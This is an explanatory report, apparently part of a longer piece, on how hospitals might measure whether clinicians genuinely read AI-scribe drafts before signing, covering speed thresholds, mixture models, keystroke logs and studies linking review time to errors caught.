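To test the rule, they looked for straightlining, which means giving the same answer to every statement in a grid. On a grid about immigration, 32.4% of those who sped straightlined, compared with 0.9% of those who didn't. Some statements in that grid express opposing views (asylum should be easier to get, there are too many people of foreign origin), so identical answers probably don't reflect a real opinion. Clicking down one column is also quicker than moving between columns, which could explain some of the link between speeding and straightlining. But people who sped often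 throughout the questionnaire also straightlined on more grids, an average of 1.9 out of 8, compared with 1.0 for everyone else.

*Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback* (Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues, 2017) provides stronger evidence because it reports experiments. Randomly chosen respondents who answered faster than 350 milliseconds a word saw a message giving them the chance to reconsider. The message reduced later speeding in all six experiments. In the one that used simple arithmetic questions, it also made the answers of one key subgroup more accurate, so the fast answers of those people, at least, had been careless.

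Neither limit suits drafts without adjustment. Three hundred milliseconds a word is 200 words a minute, which is slower than the average reader. It works for surveys because the recorded time includes choosing an answer. A 20-word question has a limit of 6 seconds, and someone reading at 238 words a minute needs 5 seconds to read it and a little longer to respond. The limit for a 300-word draft is 90 seconds, but the same reader could read all of it in 76 seconds, sign it, and be flagged. A per-word limit for drafts therefore has to assume a much faster reader.

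Zhang and Conrad also say that they wanted to find respondents who were fast more often than others, not to identify speeding by individual people on individual questions. A hospital that used their figure to accuse a doctor of reviewing one note too fast would be using it for a purpose they had ruled out.

### Mixture models

A mixture model needs no threshold in advance. It assumes that the recorded times come from two groups, a fast one and a slow one, and estimates each group's typical time, spread and share from the shape of the data. If π is the fast group's share, and f₁ and f₂ are the distributions of times in the fast and slow groups, then

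f(t) = π f₁(t) + (1 − π) f₂(t)

and the probability that a review lasting t seconds belongs to the fast group is

P(fast | t) = π f₁(t) / f(t)

Both distributions are usually lognormal, meaning the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Researchers who want a single cut-off put it at the lowest point between the two peaks.

*Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* (Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods of identifying rapid guesses on simulated test data in which the guesses were known. The lognormal mixture method was the most robust. It found a usable threshold in 98.2% of the datasets that contained rapid guesses. Its average threshold was 340 milliseconds, below the best possible threshold of about 440, so it tended to miss some guesses. In datasets without any guessing, it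 set a threshold less than 0.1% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the method based on chance accuracy. In a hospital, that error would mean identifying some clinicians as rubber-stampers when none were.

The simulated times were lognormal, so the model's main assumption was true by construction. Real data are harder to classify. In an earlier study by the same team, the threshold methods tested misclassified between 8.0% and 16.4% of responses to a real vocabulary test. Some error is unavoidable because the slowest guesses take longer than the fastest honest answers.

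A hospital's review times may well have two peaks because some drafts are short replies and others are long notes. A model that ignores length will then separate short drafts from long ones, and the result will look like a separation between clinicians who read the draft and those who didn't. The model therefore has to let the slow group's typical time rise with word count, but it can keep the fast group's constant.

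The model may also produce only one group. That could mean that everyone reads the drafts or that nobody does, and the model's output doesn't show which.

### Three rules applied to six reviews

The six reviews below and the rules' settings are invented. The fixed rule flags any review under 10 seconds. The reading-floor rule flags any review too short for someone reading at 400 words a minute, or 0.15 seconds a word, to finish the draft.

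The mixture model puts 10% of reviews in a fast group with a median review time of 4 seconds. The slow group's median is 10 seconds plus a quarter of a second per word, which is the pace of a careful reader at 240 words a minute. The natural logarithm of review time has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the fast group and 0.7 in the slow group. The model flags a review if it has more than a 50% probability of belonging to the fast group.

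| Review | What happened | Under 10 s | Below the floor | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 words in 6 s | Read in full | Flag | No flag | 17%, no flag |
| 60 words in 8 s | Skimmed | Flag | Flag | 18%, no flag |
| 400 words in 30 s | Read only the plan | No flag | Flag | Under 1%, no flag |
| 400 words in 12 s | Not read | No flag | Flag | 68%, flag |
| 400 words in 5 s | Read earlier in the scribe's app | Flag | Flag | Over 99%, flag |
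| 40 words in 15 s | Not read, talking to a colleague | No flag | No flag | Under 1%, no flag |

The rules give the same result only for the last two reviews, and both results are wrong. No threshold can correct this, because the log lacks the information needed to judge either review.

A fixed minimum review time makes sense only where all the drafts are about the same length. Otherwise, it can flag a short refill reply that the clinician did read and pass a 400-word note reviewed for 12 seconds, which is too short for anyone to read it. Raising the minimum to catch the note would also flag many more short replies.

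The reading floor correctly flags the 30-second review only if a flag means "not read in full" rather than "approved unread". Setting the floor at 1,000 words a minute removes this flag and the one on the 60-word reply. The two reviews still flagged are the same two that the mixture model flags.

In the mixture model, the probability that a review belongs to the fast group depends partly on how common fast reviews are at the hospital, which matters in a dispute over one clinician's review. If the fast group made up 40% of the hospital's reviews instead of 10%, the probability for the 12-word reply would rise from 17% to 55%, and the model would flag it even though nothing about the clinician's own review had changed. This dependence on colleagues is reasonable for estimating how common very fast reviews are, but it is a poor basis for a claim about one person. For a single document, a minimum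 review time based on a very high reading speed is safer, because it depends on how fast people can read and not on who else works at the hospital.

### How many of the flags are right

Even a fairly accurate rule for flagging fast reviews can be wrong about most of the drafts it flags. Suppose, as an invented example, that clinicians approve 100 of 1,000 drafts without reading them. A rule that flags 80% of the unread drafts and 10% of the read ones would flag 80 unread drafts and 90 read ones. Only 80 of its 170 flags, or 47%, would be right, and it would miss 20 unread drafts.

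If p is the share of drafts that go unread, s the share of those that the rule catches, and f the share of read drafts that it flags by mistake, then

share of flags that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The result depends heavily on p, which is the thing nobody knows:

| Unread drafts | Right flags per 1,000 drafts | Wrong flags per 1,000 drafts | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
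| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 77% |

The rule is therefore least reliable in hospitals where clinicians are most careful. For 90% of flags to be correct when 10% of drafts go unread, f would have to fall from 10% to just under 1%.

The share of drafts that go unread may also change during the day. Henriques and colleagues describe a study of schoolchildren in which testers flagged 4.1% of ninth-graders as disengaged on a reading test at 7 a.m. and 11.6% at 2 p.m. If the share of unread drafts rose similarly over a clinic day, the rule above would be correct about a quarter of the time in the first hour and half the time in the last. The pattern may not carry over to adults, since disengagement did not differ significantly by time of day among the 1,397 university students in Henriques and colleagues' own study.

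Judging a clinician on many reviews helps, but the usual RTE cut-off of 0.90 is far too high here. If a rule wrongly flags 10% of read drafts, a doctor who reads every draft has an expected score of exactly 0.90, and over 200 reviews nearly half of such doctors would fall below it by chance. A doctor who reads nothing would score about 0.20, so a much lower cut-off could still separate the two. This assumes that wrong flags fall at random, which they don't for a doctor who always reads in the scribe's app.

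For the organisation as a whole, the share of flagged reviews overstates the problem, but an analyst can correct it:

p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

In the example, the rule flags 17% of reviews, and the correction gives (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), so an estimated 10% of drafts went unread. This estimate is sensitive to the error rates. If f were 15% instead of 10%, the same 17% would mean that about 3% of drafts went unread. A hospital has to measure s and f on reviews where it knows what happened, such as scripted runs and observed sessions, because it can't get them from the review times alone.

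### The test on totals

Timing errors on single drafts matter less if the question is whether a clinician had time to read all of them. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition for real review as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs to review, L the time needed to review one properly, and C the reviewer time available. When the load is larger than C, the coverage ratio C / (V × L) falls below 1, and either some outputs go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, and for a hospital the difficulty is L, since nobody has established how long a proper review of an AI draft takes.

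A narrower version avoids that difficulty by replacing L with the reading floor, so it tests only whether full reading was possible. In an invented example, a supervising doctor signs 120 drafts in a day, each with 300 words of newly written text, for a total of 36,000 words. Reading them would take 36 minutes at 1,000 words a minute, a speed at which comprehension has already fallen sharply. If she was logged in for only 25 minutes that day, her coverage ratio is 0.69. She can have read at most 25,000 words, or 83 whole drafts, so she did not fully read at least 37 of them. At a more realistic 300 words a minute, she could have read at most 25 drafts.

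The test cannot identify those drafts. It also doesn't show that she approved any draft completely unread, since she could have read two-thirds of each one.

The available time has to be the most she could have had, including time in the scribe's app, on her phone, and on any earlier day when she could have opened the same drafts. Time logged in is a good starting point, but it needs a margin, since the daily totals in Stanford's intensive care log were sometimes off by more than 15 minutes. If this doctor's log was 15 minutes short, she had 40 minutes, and the proof fails if we assume she read 1,000 words a minute. It still holds at 300 words a minute, because she could have read at most 40 drafts. Adding up a month of such days makes the test stronger, since random errors partly cancel, but it doesn't correct a log that always undercounts.

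Most clinicians will pass this test easily. A doctor with 20 notes of 400 words and 30 replies of 50 words has 9,500 words to read, which takes about half an hour at 300 words a minute. If she spends four hours a day in the record, she will pass whether or not she read them. An analyst could subtract the time she spent on orders and test results, but would again have to work out which task each stretch of time belongs to. The test is most useful where one person signs for many others or approves a long queue in one sitting.

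A hospital can also run the calculation before it installs a scribe, using its own measurement of how long a careful review takes. At two minutes a draft, the supervising doctor's 120 drafts need four hours. Naito cites evidence that when promotions cut the hours patent examiners had for each application, the examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. Examiners spend hours on an application, so the effect may differ in size for drafts that take a minute or two. Patent offices cannot control how many applications arrive, but Naito notes that a hospital controls the caseload of its fixed medical staff, so a hospital whose ratio falls below 1 can give the person signing fewer drafts or more time.

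## Reading keystrokes and pauses

Review times show how long a clinician had a draft open, but not what she did with it. A keystroke log gives some of that information by recording the time of every key press. Researchers have used these logs for more than twenty years to study how people write and translate, including how they correct machine-produced text.

### What a keystroke log contains

One standard tool is Inputlog, a free program that runs while someone writes in Microsoft Word or other Windows software. Its developers, Leijten and Van Waes, explain in *Designing Keystroke Logging Research in Writing Studies* (2020) that it times every key press, mouse action and change of window to the millisecond. In Word, it also records where in the document each change is made, the length of the text at that moment, and what the writer copies and pastes.

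In Leijten and Van Waes's sample log, a writer types "This is", deletes "is" with two backspaces and types "was". The finished text would not show this change. The writer types the first letter about two minutes after recording starts, and Leijten and Van Waes point out that the researcher has to decide whether the writer spent those minutes planning or, say, listening to instructions. Anyone interpreting a long pause before a clinician's first edit has to make the same decision.

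Researchers calculate a few standard measures from the raw log. A pause is a gap between keystrokes longer than a chosen threshold, often 2 seconds, and a burst is the typing between two pauses. The position of each deletion or insertion shows whether the writer was fixing the word she had just typed or had gone back to an earlier paragraph.

In another of Leijten and Van Waes's examples, a writer typed 452 words to produce a text of 355. With a threshold of 0.2 seconds, the log contains 1,154 pauses, which took up 25 of the 43 minutes. The median pause was 0.4 seconds, so a threshold of 0.5 seconds would remove more than half of them.

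### What researchers infer from pauses

The usual assumption is that people stop typing when they have to think, and that longer pauses mean harder thinking. This has some support. A single writer paused for an average of 0.31 seconds within words and 0.47 seconds before words, and for longer at the sentence and paragraph level, where there is more to plan.

But a fixed threshold treats fast and slow typists alike. Leijten and Van Waes recommend a five-minute copying task to measure each person's typing speed, and newer methods set the threshold from the person's own keystrokes. Bandaru, Carl and Ren (2026), in *Assessing Pause Thresholds for empirical Translation Process Research*, compared several of these methods on 478 translation sessions. They also fitted mixture models, which separated the gaps between keystrokes into three groups that they interpret as fluent typing, brief unintentional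 halts and deliberate stops to think.

They then compared the pause thresholds with eye-tracking data from the same sessions. In theory, longer fixations also indicate harder thinking, so sessions with a high threshold between short and long fixations should also have a high threshold between short and long pauses. The correlations were all positive but modest, from 0.12 to 0.43.

The signal seems less robust than Bandaru and colleagues claim. Their test compares whole sessions and doesn't check what anyone was looking at during a particular pause. The translators were also writing from scratch, so most of their pauses were breaks in their own typing. A clinician with a draft in front of her may type nothing for a minute because she is reading.

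Software that labels the stages of writing automatically can mislabel or miss silent reading. *IRIS* (2026), a tool for exploring a document's writing history, treats a long pause before a burst of text as planning, and a stretch of editing as reviewing only if it contains more than three deletions. These rules may suit essay writing, but with an AI draft they would label a clinician's silent reading as planning if she then typed something, and would not label it if she didn't.

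### Correcting machine translation

The best-studied case of people correcting machine text is post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine translation. Like a clinician reviewing an AI draft, the translator reads fluent text she didn't write, decides whether it is right and corrects any errors. But she can compare it with the original, whereas a clinician checking a visit note relies mostly on memory.

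In 2001 the translation researcher Hans Krings divided the effort of post-editing into three kinds. Temporal effort is the time it takes, technical effort is the physical work of deleting, inserting and moving text, and cognitive effort is the thinking. Daems, Vandepitte and colleagues (2017) explain in *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact* that these are related, since thinking and typing both take time, but that more typing doesn't necessarily mean more thinking. A translator can retype a long name without thinking, then spend half a minute choosing a preposition.

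Evidence is mixed on whether time, keystrokes and thought rise and fall together, so a hospital can't assume that counting keystrokes is enough. Cumbreño and Aranberri (2019), in *Comparison of temporal, technical and cognitive dimension measurements for post-editing effort*, asked seven professional translators to correct 60 machine-translated sentences that isolated six types of error. The correlations between time, keystrokes and translators' reported effort were below 0.4. Correcting missing words and mistranslations took more keystrokes and felt harder than correcting other errors, but took about as long.

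In a larger experiment with 68 translation students, Wang, Jia and Carl found that all their measures of effort were positively correlated, though they didn't always change together. Students typed less and did less mental work when correcting output from a neural translation system than from an older, phrase-based one, but they weren't always significantly faster.

Keystrokes also depend heavily on who is typing. In *Post-editing time as a measure of cognitive effort*, Koponen, Aziz and colleagues proposed time as a sign of thought because a count of edits misses some of it. According to Daems and colleagues, translators in that study took longer over sentences with more demanding errors, but the number of keystrokes was unrelated to the type of error and varied more from one person to another.

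Reviewers may also edit different amounts because they disagree about what the job is. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators made an average of about 8 edits per 100 words, while experts in language technology made more than 18. The paper suggests that the translators were following established guidelines for post-editing. Clinicians could differ in the same way. One who thinks her job is to catch clinical mistakes will leave a clumsy sentence alone, while a colleague who cares about style will rewrite it. The colleague's log will contain many more keystrokes, although she may have checked fewer facts.

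In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) logged professional translators as they corrected biomedical abstracts and social media posts. Those working into Italian changed about 5% of the text, and those working into Dutch about 14%. When the software highlighted possible errors, the Italian rate more than doubled and the Dutch rate fell by a third. Each condition had only three translators per language, so individual habits may explain much of these differences. The researchers found that whether a passage went unedited depended strongly on the translator.

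They found no clear relationship between a translator's speed and how much she improved the text, so working fast was not a sign of neglect, at least for these professionals.

### Pause ratios and unedited drafts

Translation researchers turned to pauses in the hope of learning more about translators' thinking. The simplest measure is the pause ratio, the share of editing time that a translator spends pausing. In 2006, Sharon O'Brien expected a higher ratio for sentences with features that machines translate badly, but found no significant difference.

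Lacruz, Shreve and Angelone (2012), in *Average Pause Ratio as an Indicator of Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing*, suspected that the pause ratio was too crude, because it treats one long pause and many short ones alike. If a translator spends T seconds on W words, with n pauses that add up to P seconds, their alternative is

average pause ratio = (P / n) / (T / W)

Suppose a translator spends 80 seconds on a 20-word sentence, or 4 seconds a word, and pauses for 40 of those seconds. Two pauses of 20 seconds give an average pause ratio of 20/4, or 5. Forty pauses of 1 second give 1/4, or 0.25. The ordinary pause ratio is 40/80, or 0.5, in both cases.

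Lacruz and colleagues measured pauses as one professional translator corrected part of a software manual. They classed a sentence as demanding if he made at least four distinct edits and as easier if he made two or fewer. The eight demanding sentences took a mean of 111.5 seconds, compared with 62.0 for the five easier ones. The demanding sentences had a lower average pause ratio (0.60 compared with 1.34) because they contained more short pauses. The ordinary pause ratio did not differ significantly between the two groups.

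This evidence has another weakness besides the sample of one. The researchers used the number of edits to decide which sentences were demanding, and edits tend to come with short pauses. The measure may therefore reflect editing more than thought.

The average pause ratio can't measure effort when a clinician reads a draft and changes nothing. Her log then contains one pause lasting the whole review, so P equals T, n is 1 and the formula reduces to W, the word count. A 150-word draft gets a ratio of 150 whether she studied it for two minutes or signed it after three seconds. A high ratio means little effort, so both reviews would look almost effortless.

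### Editing text from a language model

Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, analysed 869 keystroke logs of people revising abstracts of computer science papers. Some abstracts were the published versions and others came from a language model. The editors had relevant expertise and an incentive to produce a version that at least two reviewers would accept. The researchers divided the logs into bursts, with a new burst starting after any pause longer than 2 seconds or any large jump to another part of the text.

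The median pause before a burst was 34 seconds, and the median burst lasted 16 seconds. So even people with a good reason to edit went for long stretches without typing. They were presumably reading for much of that time, though the log doesn't record it. The standard deviation of the pauses was over five minutes, so some pauses were probably breaks.

Editors with at least a master's degree also worked differently when they learned that an abstract came from AI. The share of bursts that restructured the text was 16 percentage points lower, and the share that replaced wording in place was 19 points higher. Clinicians generally know that software wrote their drafts, so they may also prefer small replacements. A log with a few small changes could reflect that preference, so it isn't good evidence that the clinician read the draft superficially.

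A long list of changes isn't good evidence of a useful review either. Da Silva and colleagues scored the abstracts on qualities such as clear sentence structure, and found that edits to the best passages tended to lower their scores. Some of that drop is expected, since very high scores tend to fall anyway, but it suggests that people often edit text that was better left alone.

### Typing less without editing faster

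Studies of AI drafts in health records rarely have a full keystroke log. At Capio, Sanmark and colleagues had the times of the first and last edits to each note. At Inova, Kashiouris and colleagues had emergency clinicians' editing time and the number of characters they typed by hand. A character count doesn't show where the clinician typed, so it can't distinguish a corrected dose from a friendlier greeting.

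Inova's clinicians typed 722 fewer characters in a note that started as an AI draft than in a conventional one. But editing time did not differ significantly between AI notes and conventional notes by the same clinician. AI notes took a median of 10 seconds longer to edit.

At about 6 characters a word, 722 characters is 120 words, which take three minutes to type at 40 words a minute. If editing time stayed the same with three minutes less typing, clinicians must have spent those minutes on something else, and reading the draft seems the obvious candidate.

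This argument has a serious flaw: Inova's editing clock starts only once a first draft exists, so it excludes the time a clinician spends composing a conventional note. If most of the 722 characters belonged to that first draft, the clock did not count the time spent typing them, and there are no three minutes of editing time to account for.

The two results also come from different comparisons. The character count compares all AI notes with all conventional notes without adjusting for who wrote them, so the difference may partly reflect which clinicians used the scribe most. In the same comparison, editing time was 22 seconds shorter for AI notes. The confidence interval for the paired comparison runs from 1 minute less to about a minute and a half more, so the true change could be a decrease or an increase.

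Typing can fall a good deal without a measurable fall in editing time, much as Wang and colleagues found with neural translation. With AI drafts, this could happen if clinicians read the drafts closely, or if they barely read them and spend the time on other sections of the note. A hospital therefore can't tell from a drop in typed characters whether its clinicians are reviewing more or less carefully.

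### One letter, key by key

The invented log below shows how much more a full record contains. In it, a clinician reviews a 150-word letter (about 900 characters) to a patient. Each position is the number of characters from the start of the letter.

| Time | Event | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Opens the letter | |
| 38.0 s | Clicks after "500" (mg) in the last paragraph | 811 |
| 38.6 to 39.4 s | Deletes "500" with 3 backspaces | 811 to 808 |
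| 41.9 to 42.7 s | Types "850" | 808 to 811 |
| 47.0 s | Clicks after "Dear Ms Hall" | 12 |
| 47.5 to 48.9 s | Deletes "Ms Hall" with 7 backspaces | 12 to 5 |
| 49.2 to 49.9 s | Types "Ruth" | 5 to 9 |
| 52.0 s | Signs the letter | |

A 2-second threshold gives four pauses (38, 2.5, 4.3 and 2.1 seconds) and three bursts. With a 3-second threshold, deleting "500" and typing "850" become a single burst, which better describes one correction.

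The safest inference is that she looked at the dose, since she could hardly have replaced the number without seeing it. The log doesn't show whether 850 is the right dose.

It is less certain whether she read the rest of the letter before reaching the dose. The dose is about 135 words in, and someone reading at 238 words a minute would get there in 34 seconds, so a first click at 38 seconds is consistent with reading straight from the top. The timing fits equally well if she spoke to a colleague for half a minute and then went directly to the dose because she remembered changing it during the visit.

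An early edit near the end of a document is more informative. If she had clicked on the dose after 5 seconds, she would have had to read more than 1,600 words a minute to cover everything before it. Unless she had seen the letter earlier, that would mean she had skipped most of the text before the dose, though she could still have read it afterwards.

During the 2.5-second pause between deleting the old dose and typing the new one, the clinician might have been recalling the dose, or she might have glanced at a note on her desk. If she had looked the dose up in the medication list, a log that recorded window changes would show it.

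The new greeting shows little more than that she looked at the first line of the letter. Some doctors would make that change in every letter, including ones they hadn't read. Yet changing the greeting took 11 keystrokes, while changing the dose took 6. Under the rule in *IRIS*, the greeting change would count as reviewing because it involved seven deletions, but the dose change, with three, would not.

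The clinician signed 2.1 seconds after her last keystroke, so she didn't reread the whole letter after editing it. The log contains no evidence that she read the middle paragraph. If that paragraph contained a wrong test result, she may have read the result and missed the error, or she may never have looked at it.

In this review, the clinician typed 7 characters, most of them in the greeting, with 11 seconds between the first and last edits. A health record that kept only a character count and the times of those two edits would show only the 7 characters and the 11 seconds.

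### Reviews that leave few keystrokes

Suppose the draft had given the dose as 850 mg and begun "Dear Ruth". The same clinician, reading just as carefully, would have typed nothing, as would a colleague who signed it unread. As drafts improve, more reviews will involve no typing, and keystrokes will be weaker evidence of whether the clinician read the draft.

A long run of unedited drafts can be evidence that a clinician isn't reading them, if the drafts are known to need work. In an invented example, a careful reader would change something in 40% of a clinic's drafts, while someone who doesn't read them would change something in 5%, mostly greetings. The non-reader is then only about 1.6 times as likely as the careful reader to leave one draft unedited (95% against 60%), but nearly 10,000 times as likely to leave twenty in a row unedited, provided the drafts are independent and typical of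 the clinic. If the careful reader would also change only 5%, even a thousand unedited drafts would be no evidence that the clinician hadn't read them.

A clinician can also make large changes with few keystrokes. She might delete a selected paragraph with one key and dictate a new one, type a short code that the health record expands into a stock paragraph, or paste in text from an earlier note. Inputlog can record pasting, and dictation through one common speech program, but a count of characters typed by hand leaves out all of this text. The count is therefore a poor guide to how much text a clinician added to either an AI note or a conventional one. At Inova, 9.4% of AI notes and 18.3% of conventional notes contained text copied forward from earlier documents.

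Comparing the AI draft with the signed version catches changes that the clinician dictated or pasted, but misses edits that she later reversed. Daems and colleagues describe the same weakness in measures based on the finished translation. A clinician might change a dose from 500 to 850, look it up, find that the draft was right and change it back. The two versions would be identical even though she had checked the dose carefully. A keystroke log would keep both changes, with their times and positions, and would be more useful if it also recorded whether she typed, dictated or pasted each one.

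## Testing whether longer reviews catch more errors

Review time is worth measuring only if it is related to how many errors clinicians catch. Researchers can test this by giving clinicians drafts with known errors and checking whether they catch more of them when they take longer or are less hurried.

Review clearly helps. O'Kane and colleagues cite research on notes produced by speech recognition, in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But that research compares notes before and after review, so it doesn't show whether a two-minute review catches more errors than a 20-second one. Very little research on clinical drafts has looked at this question.

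### Two studies that recorded both time and errors

The closest test is a pilot study by Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*. One qualified radiologist and two residents each reported 20 chest CT scans, half from a standard template and half from a simulated AI draft. In half the cases, the researchers had GPT-4 put one to three errors into the draft, such as an invented finding or a missing one. They timed each report from opening the case to signing the report.

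The median time was 573 seconds with the template and 435 with the draft. Signed reports averaged 0.38 clinically significant errors with the template and 0.27 with the draft, a difference that could easily be chance. Acosta and colleagues did not analyse whether longer reviews caught more of the seeded errors. They would have had few errors to analyse, since 0.27 per report is only about eight in 30 reports. The time also included reading the scan, so a longer time could have been spent on the images rather than the draft.

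Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, timed proofreading as a separate task. Twelve radiologists each checked 100 emergency reports from a Chinese hospital, which contained 64 deliberately inserted errors. Their average times ranged from 109 to 193 seconds a report, and they caught between 36% and 94% of the errors.

Shen and colleagues did not test whether slower readers caught more errors, and experience could explain much of the range in detection rates. The four residents caught 36% to 53% of the errors and the four senior radiologists 72% to 94%. If the residents were also the slowest readers, reading slowly would appear to reduce the number of errors caught. Many of the errors were also visible in the text, such as a finding in the left finger that became the right finger in the conclusion, but a wrong dose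 in a visit note may not contradict anything else in the note.

A hospital could instead have auditors check signed notes for errors, then compare review times for notes where they found errors and notes where they found none. The result would depend heavily on the auditors. Fox and colleagues used AI models to check suspected errors in scribes' notes, and the share the models confirmed went from 9.3% to 79.0% when only their instruction changed. Auditors would also miss every error the clinician had corrected before signing, unless they had the original drafts too.

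### When someone else sets the pace

The best evidence that haste causes misses comes from an experiment in which the researchers set the reading speed. Five radiologists each reported 12 scans at their normal speed and another 12, of similar complexity, at twice that speed. They had major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed (10%) and 16 of 60 at double speed (27%), and four of the five did worse when rushed. The scans each radiologist read quickly were chosen at random, so harder scans are unlikely to explain the extra misses.

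The experiment was small, and reading scans is different from reviewing a draft before signing it. A radiologist searches a large set of images for something nobody has pointed out, while a clinician reads a page or less about a patient she has just seen. Halving the time probably does some harm in both cases, but the experiment doesn't show how much it would harm a review that normally takes 40 seconds.

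Patent examiners also have their time set for them. In the study by Frakes and Wasserman that Naito cites, examiners searched less and granted weaker patents after promotion cut the time they were given for each application. This has an advantage over comparing fast and slow examiners, because the cut depends on promotion and not on how hard an application looks. But other things change with promotion too, including experience.

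The effect is probably a different size for drafts, but the drop in searching might carry over. A clinician short of time might still read every word of a draft but stop opening the medication list to check the draft against it.

Experiments on AI advice have mostly varied access to the AI, not the time people had to judge its advice. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reviews several. In one, management consultants worked on a problem that researchers chose because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took an average of 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time, compared with 30.9 minutes and 70.6% for those with GPT-4. The faster group did worse, but the bad advice might have misled them just as often if they had taken longer. In another experiment, physicians with AI help took about two minutes longer per case and reasoned better, but the improvement might have come from the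 AI's help rather than the extra time.

A study of short texts suggests extra time may matter only up to a point. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) showed 251 judges pairs of opinion pieces and asked which one a human had written. Both writers had used the same chatbot, but one had seen a warning that software would check for AI text. The fastest quarter of responses, under 10.6 seconds, were close to chance. In each of the other three quarters, judges picked the warned writer's text 55% to 57% of the time.

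The software made judges wait 10 seconds before choosing, and the two previews together had about 300 words, so hardly anyone in the fastest quarter can have read both. Compulsory delays like the one in Capio's scribe may therefore not make clinicians read the draft. But the judges weren't looking for errors, and they chose their own pace, so people who didn't care about the task may have been both quick and careless.

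### When reviewers set their own pace

In *Computed tomographic colonography*, Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019) estimated review times from time stamps, much as an analyst would with an audit log. They studied 5,191 CT scans of the colon read by seven radiologists at two British hospitals. The time for each scan was the gap between signing its report and signing the previous one. They excluded gaps under 5 minutes or over 60, which probably reflected batch signing or interruptions.

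Slower radiologists found more polyps (growths that can turn into cancer). Each 16% increase in reading time was associated with a 1% increase in the detection rate. The association was statistically significant but weak, and it was based on seven radiologists.

Obaro and colleagues calculated each radiologist's reading time only from scans she had reported as normal. When a radiologist finds a polyp, measuring and describing it lengthens the reading. If they had included those scans, radiologists who found more polyps would have had longer reading times for that reason alone, and reading slowly would have seemed to help them find polyps.

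They also compared each radiologist with the average for her own hospital, because comparing the two hospitals directly could be misleading. Radiologists at one hospital took 17.4 minutes over a normal scan and found confirmed polyps in 12.2% of patients. Those at the other took 34.6 minutes and found them in 9.5%. These figures alone would suggest that faster reading finds more polyps, but different software and patients could explain the gap.

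Clinicians can also become less attentive without spending less time. In a study by Obaro and colleagues, radiologists found confirmed polyps in 12.3% of the first scans they read in a day, but in 7.6% of the fifth and later ones. The study describes the decline as consistent across the two hospitals, but at the slower one, reading time did not change over the day. A clinician signing her thirtieth draft of the day could likewise take her usual 40 seconds and notice less.

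Other radiology studies give mixed results. Yee's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* reports that scans with diagnostic errors had longer reading times and came from busier shifts. Difficult scans may take longer and also be easier to get wrong. That seems more likely than the headline's suggestion that the errors are the cause, since errors can hardly make a shift busier. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes two years of data from a London teaching hospital, where speed appeared to matter less than other human and technical factors.

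Slow readers aren't always careful, either. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that many slower radiologists say they are being more careful, but it also cautions that much of the research rests on a few radiologists and a limited number of scans. A clinician can be slow because she is new, tired or reading in her second language, so comparing her with a faster colleague doesn't isolate the effect of review time.

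### How difficulty can reverse the result

The table below uses invented data for 400 drafts, each with one error. Half are easy, such as short replies about refills, and half are hard, such as notes for patients with many conditions. Clinicians usually spend longer on the hard drafts.

| Drafts | Short reviews: errors caught | Long reviews: errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 128 of 160 (80%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
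| Hard | 12 of 40 (30%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| All | 140 of 200 (70%) | 116 of 200 (58%) |

Long reviews catch more errors than short ones in both easy and hard drafts, but fewer overall. This is because 80% of the long reviews are of hard drafts, where errors are difficult to spot however long the clinician takes. A manager who saw only the overall results in the bottom row might conclude that clinicians should review drafts faster.

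Weighting the two kinds of draft equally removes the reversal. Short reviews then catch 55% of errors (the average of 80% and 30%) and long reviews 70%. But this works only if the analyst can tell which drafts are hard. Word count, the number of medications and the type of visit capture some of the difficulty. The log has no field for whether the patient changed her story halfway through the conversation, though those conversations may be the hardest to check.

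### Time spent correcting and rewording

Like difficulty, the time spent correcting errors can make the result misleading. Suppose each draft contains one error, and a clinician reads every draft for 40 seconds and notices half of the errors. Each time she notices one, she spends another 20 seconds correcting it. Her reviews will take 60 seconds when she catches the error and 40 seconds when she misses it. The data would show a perfect relation between review time and errors caught, even though she spent the same time reading every draft.

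An analyst with a keystroke log can subtract the seconds spent on the correction from the review time. Ending the measurement when the correction begins would make reviews that caught an error look too short, because the clinician may still have half the draft to read. Obaro and colleagues' approach also works for drafts. The analyst can measure how long each clinician takes to review correct drafts and compare that with the share of errors she catches in the others.

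Rewording causes a similar problem. Sanmark and colleagues could not determine whether the edits at Capio were clinically necessary or mainly changes to style and tone. Time spent making a letter friendlier lengthens the review without helping the clinician catch a wrong dose.

How clinicians use their time can therefore matter more than how much they take. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared clinicians who received an AI tool's feedback on their notes with clinicians who did not. Visits in which the tool raised more warnings took longer, but among visits of the same length, the clinicians with feedback made fewer treatment errors.

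### Reviewers who looked at the source

Lijo's own experiment, from October 2026, separates looking something up from taking longer. The reviewers were all runs of one language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Lijo writes that the results are not direct evidence about human reviewers.

In each run, the model checked a short brief containing nine financial figures from three companies. The brief was either correct or had one wrong figure. The model could look up one line of a company's published accounts at a time, so checking all nine figures took nine lookups. In its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as 10 hours.

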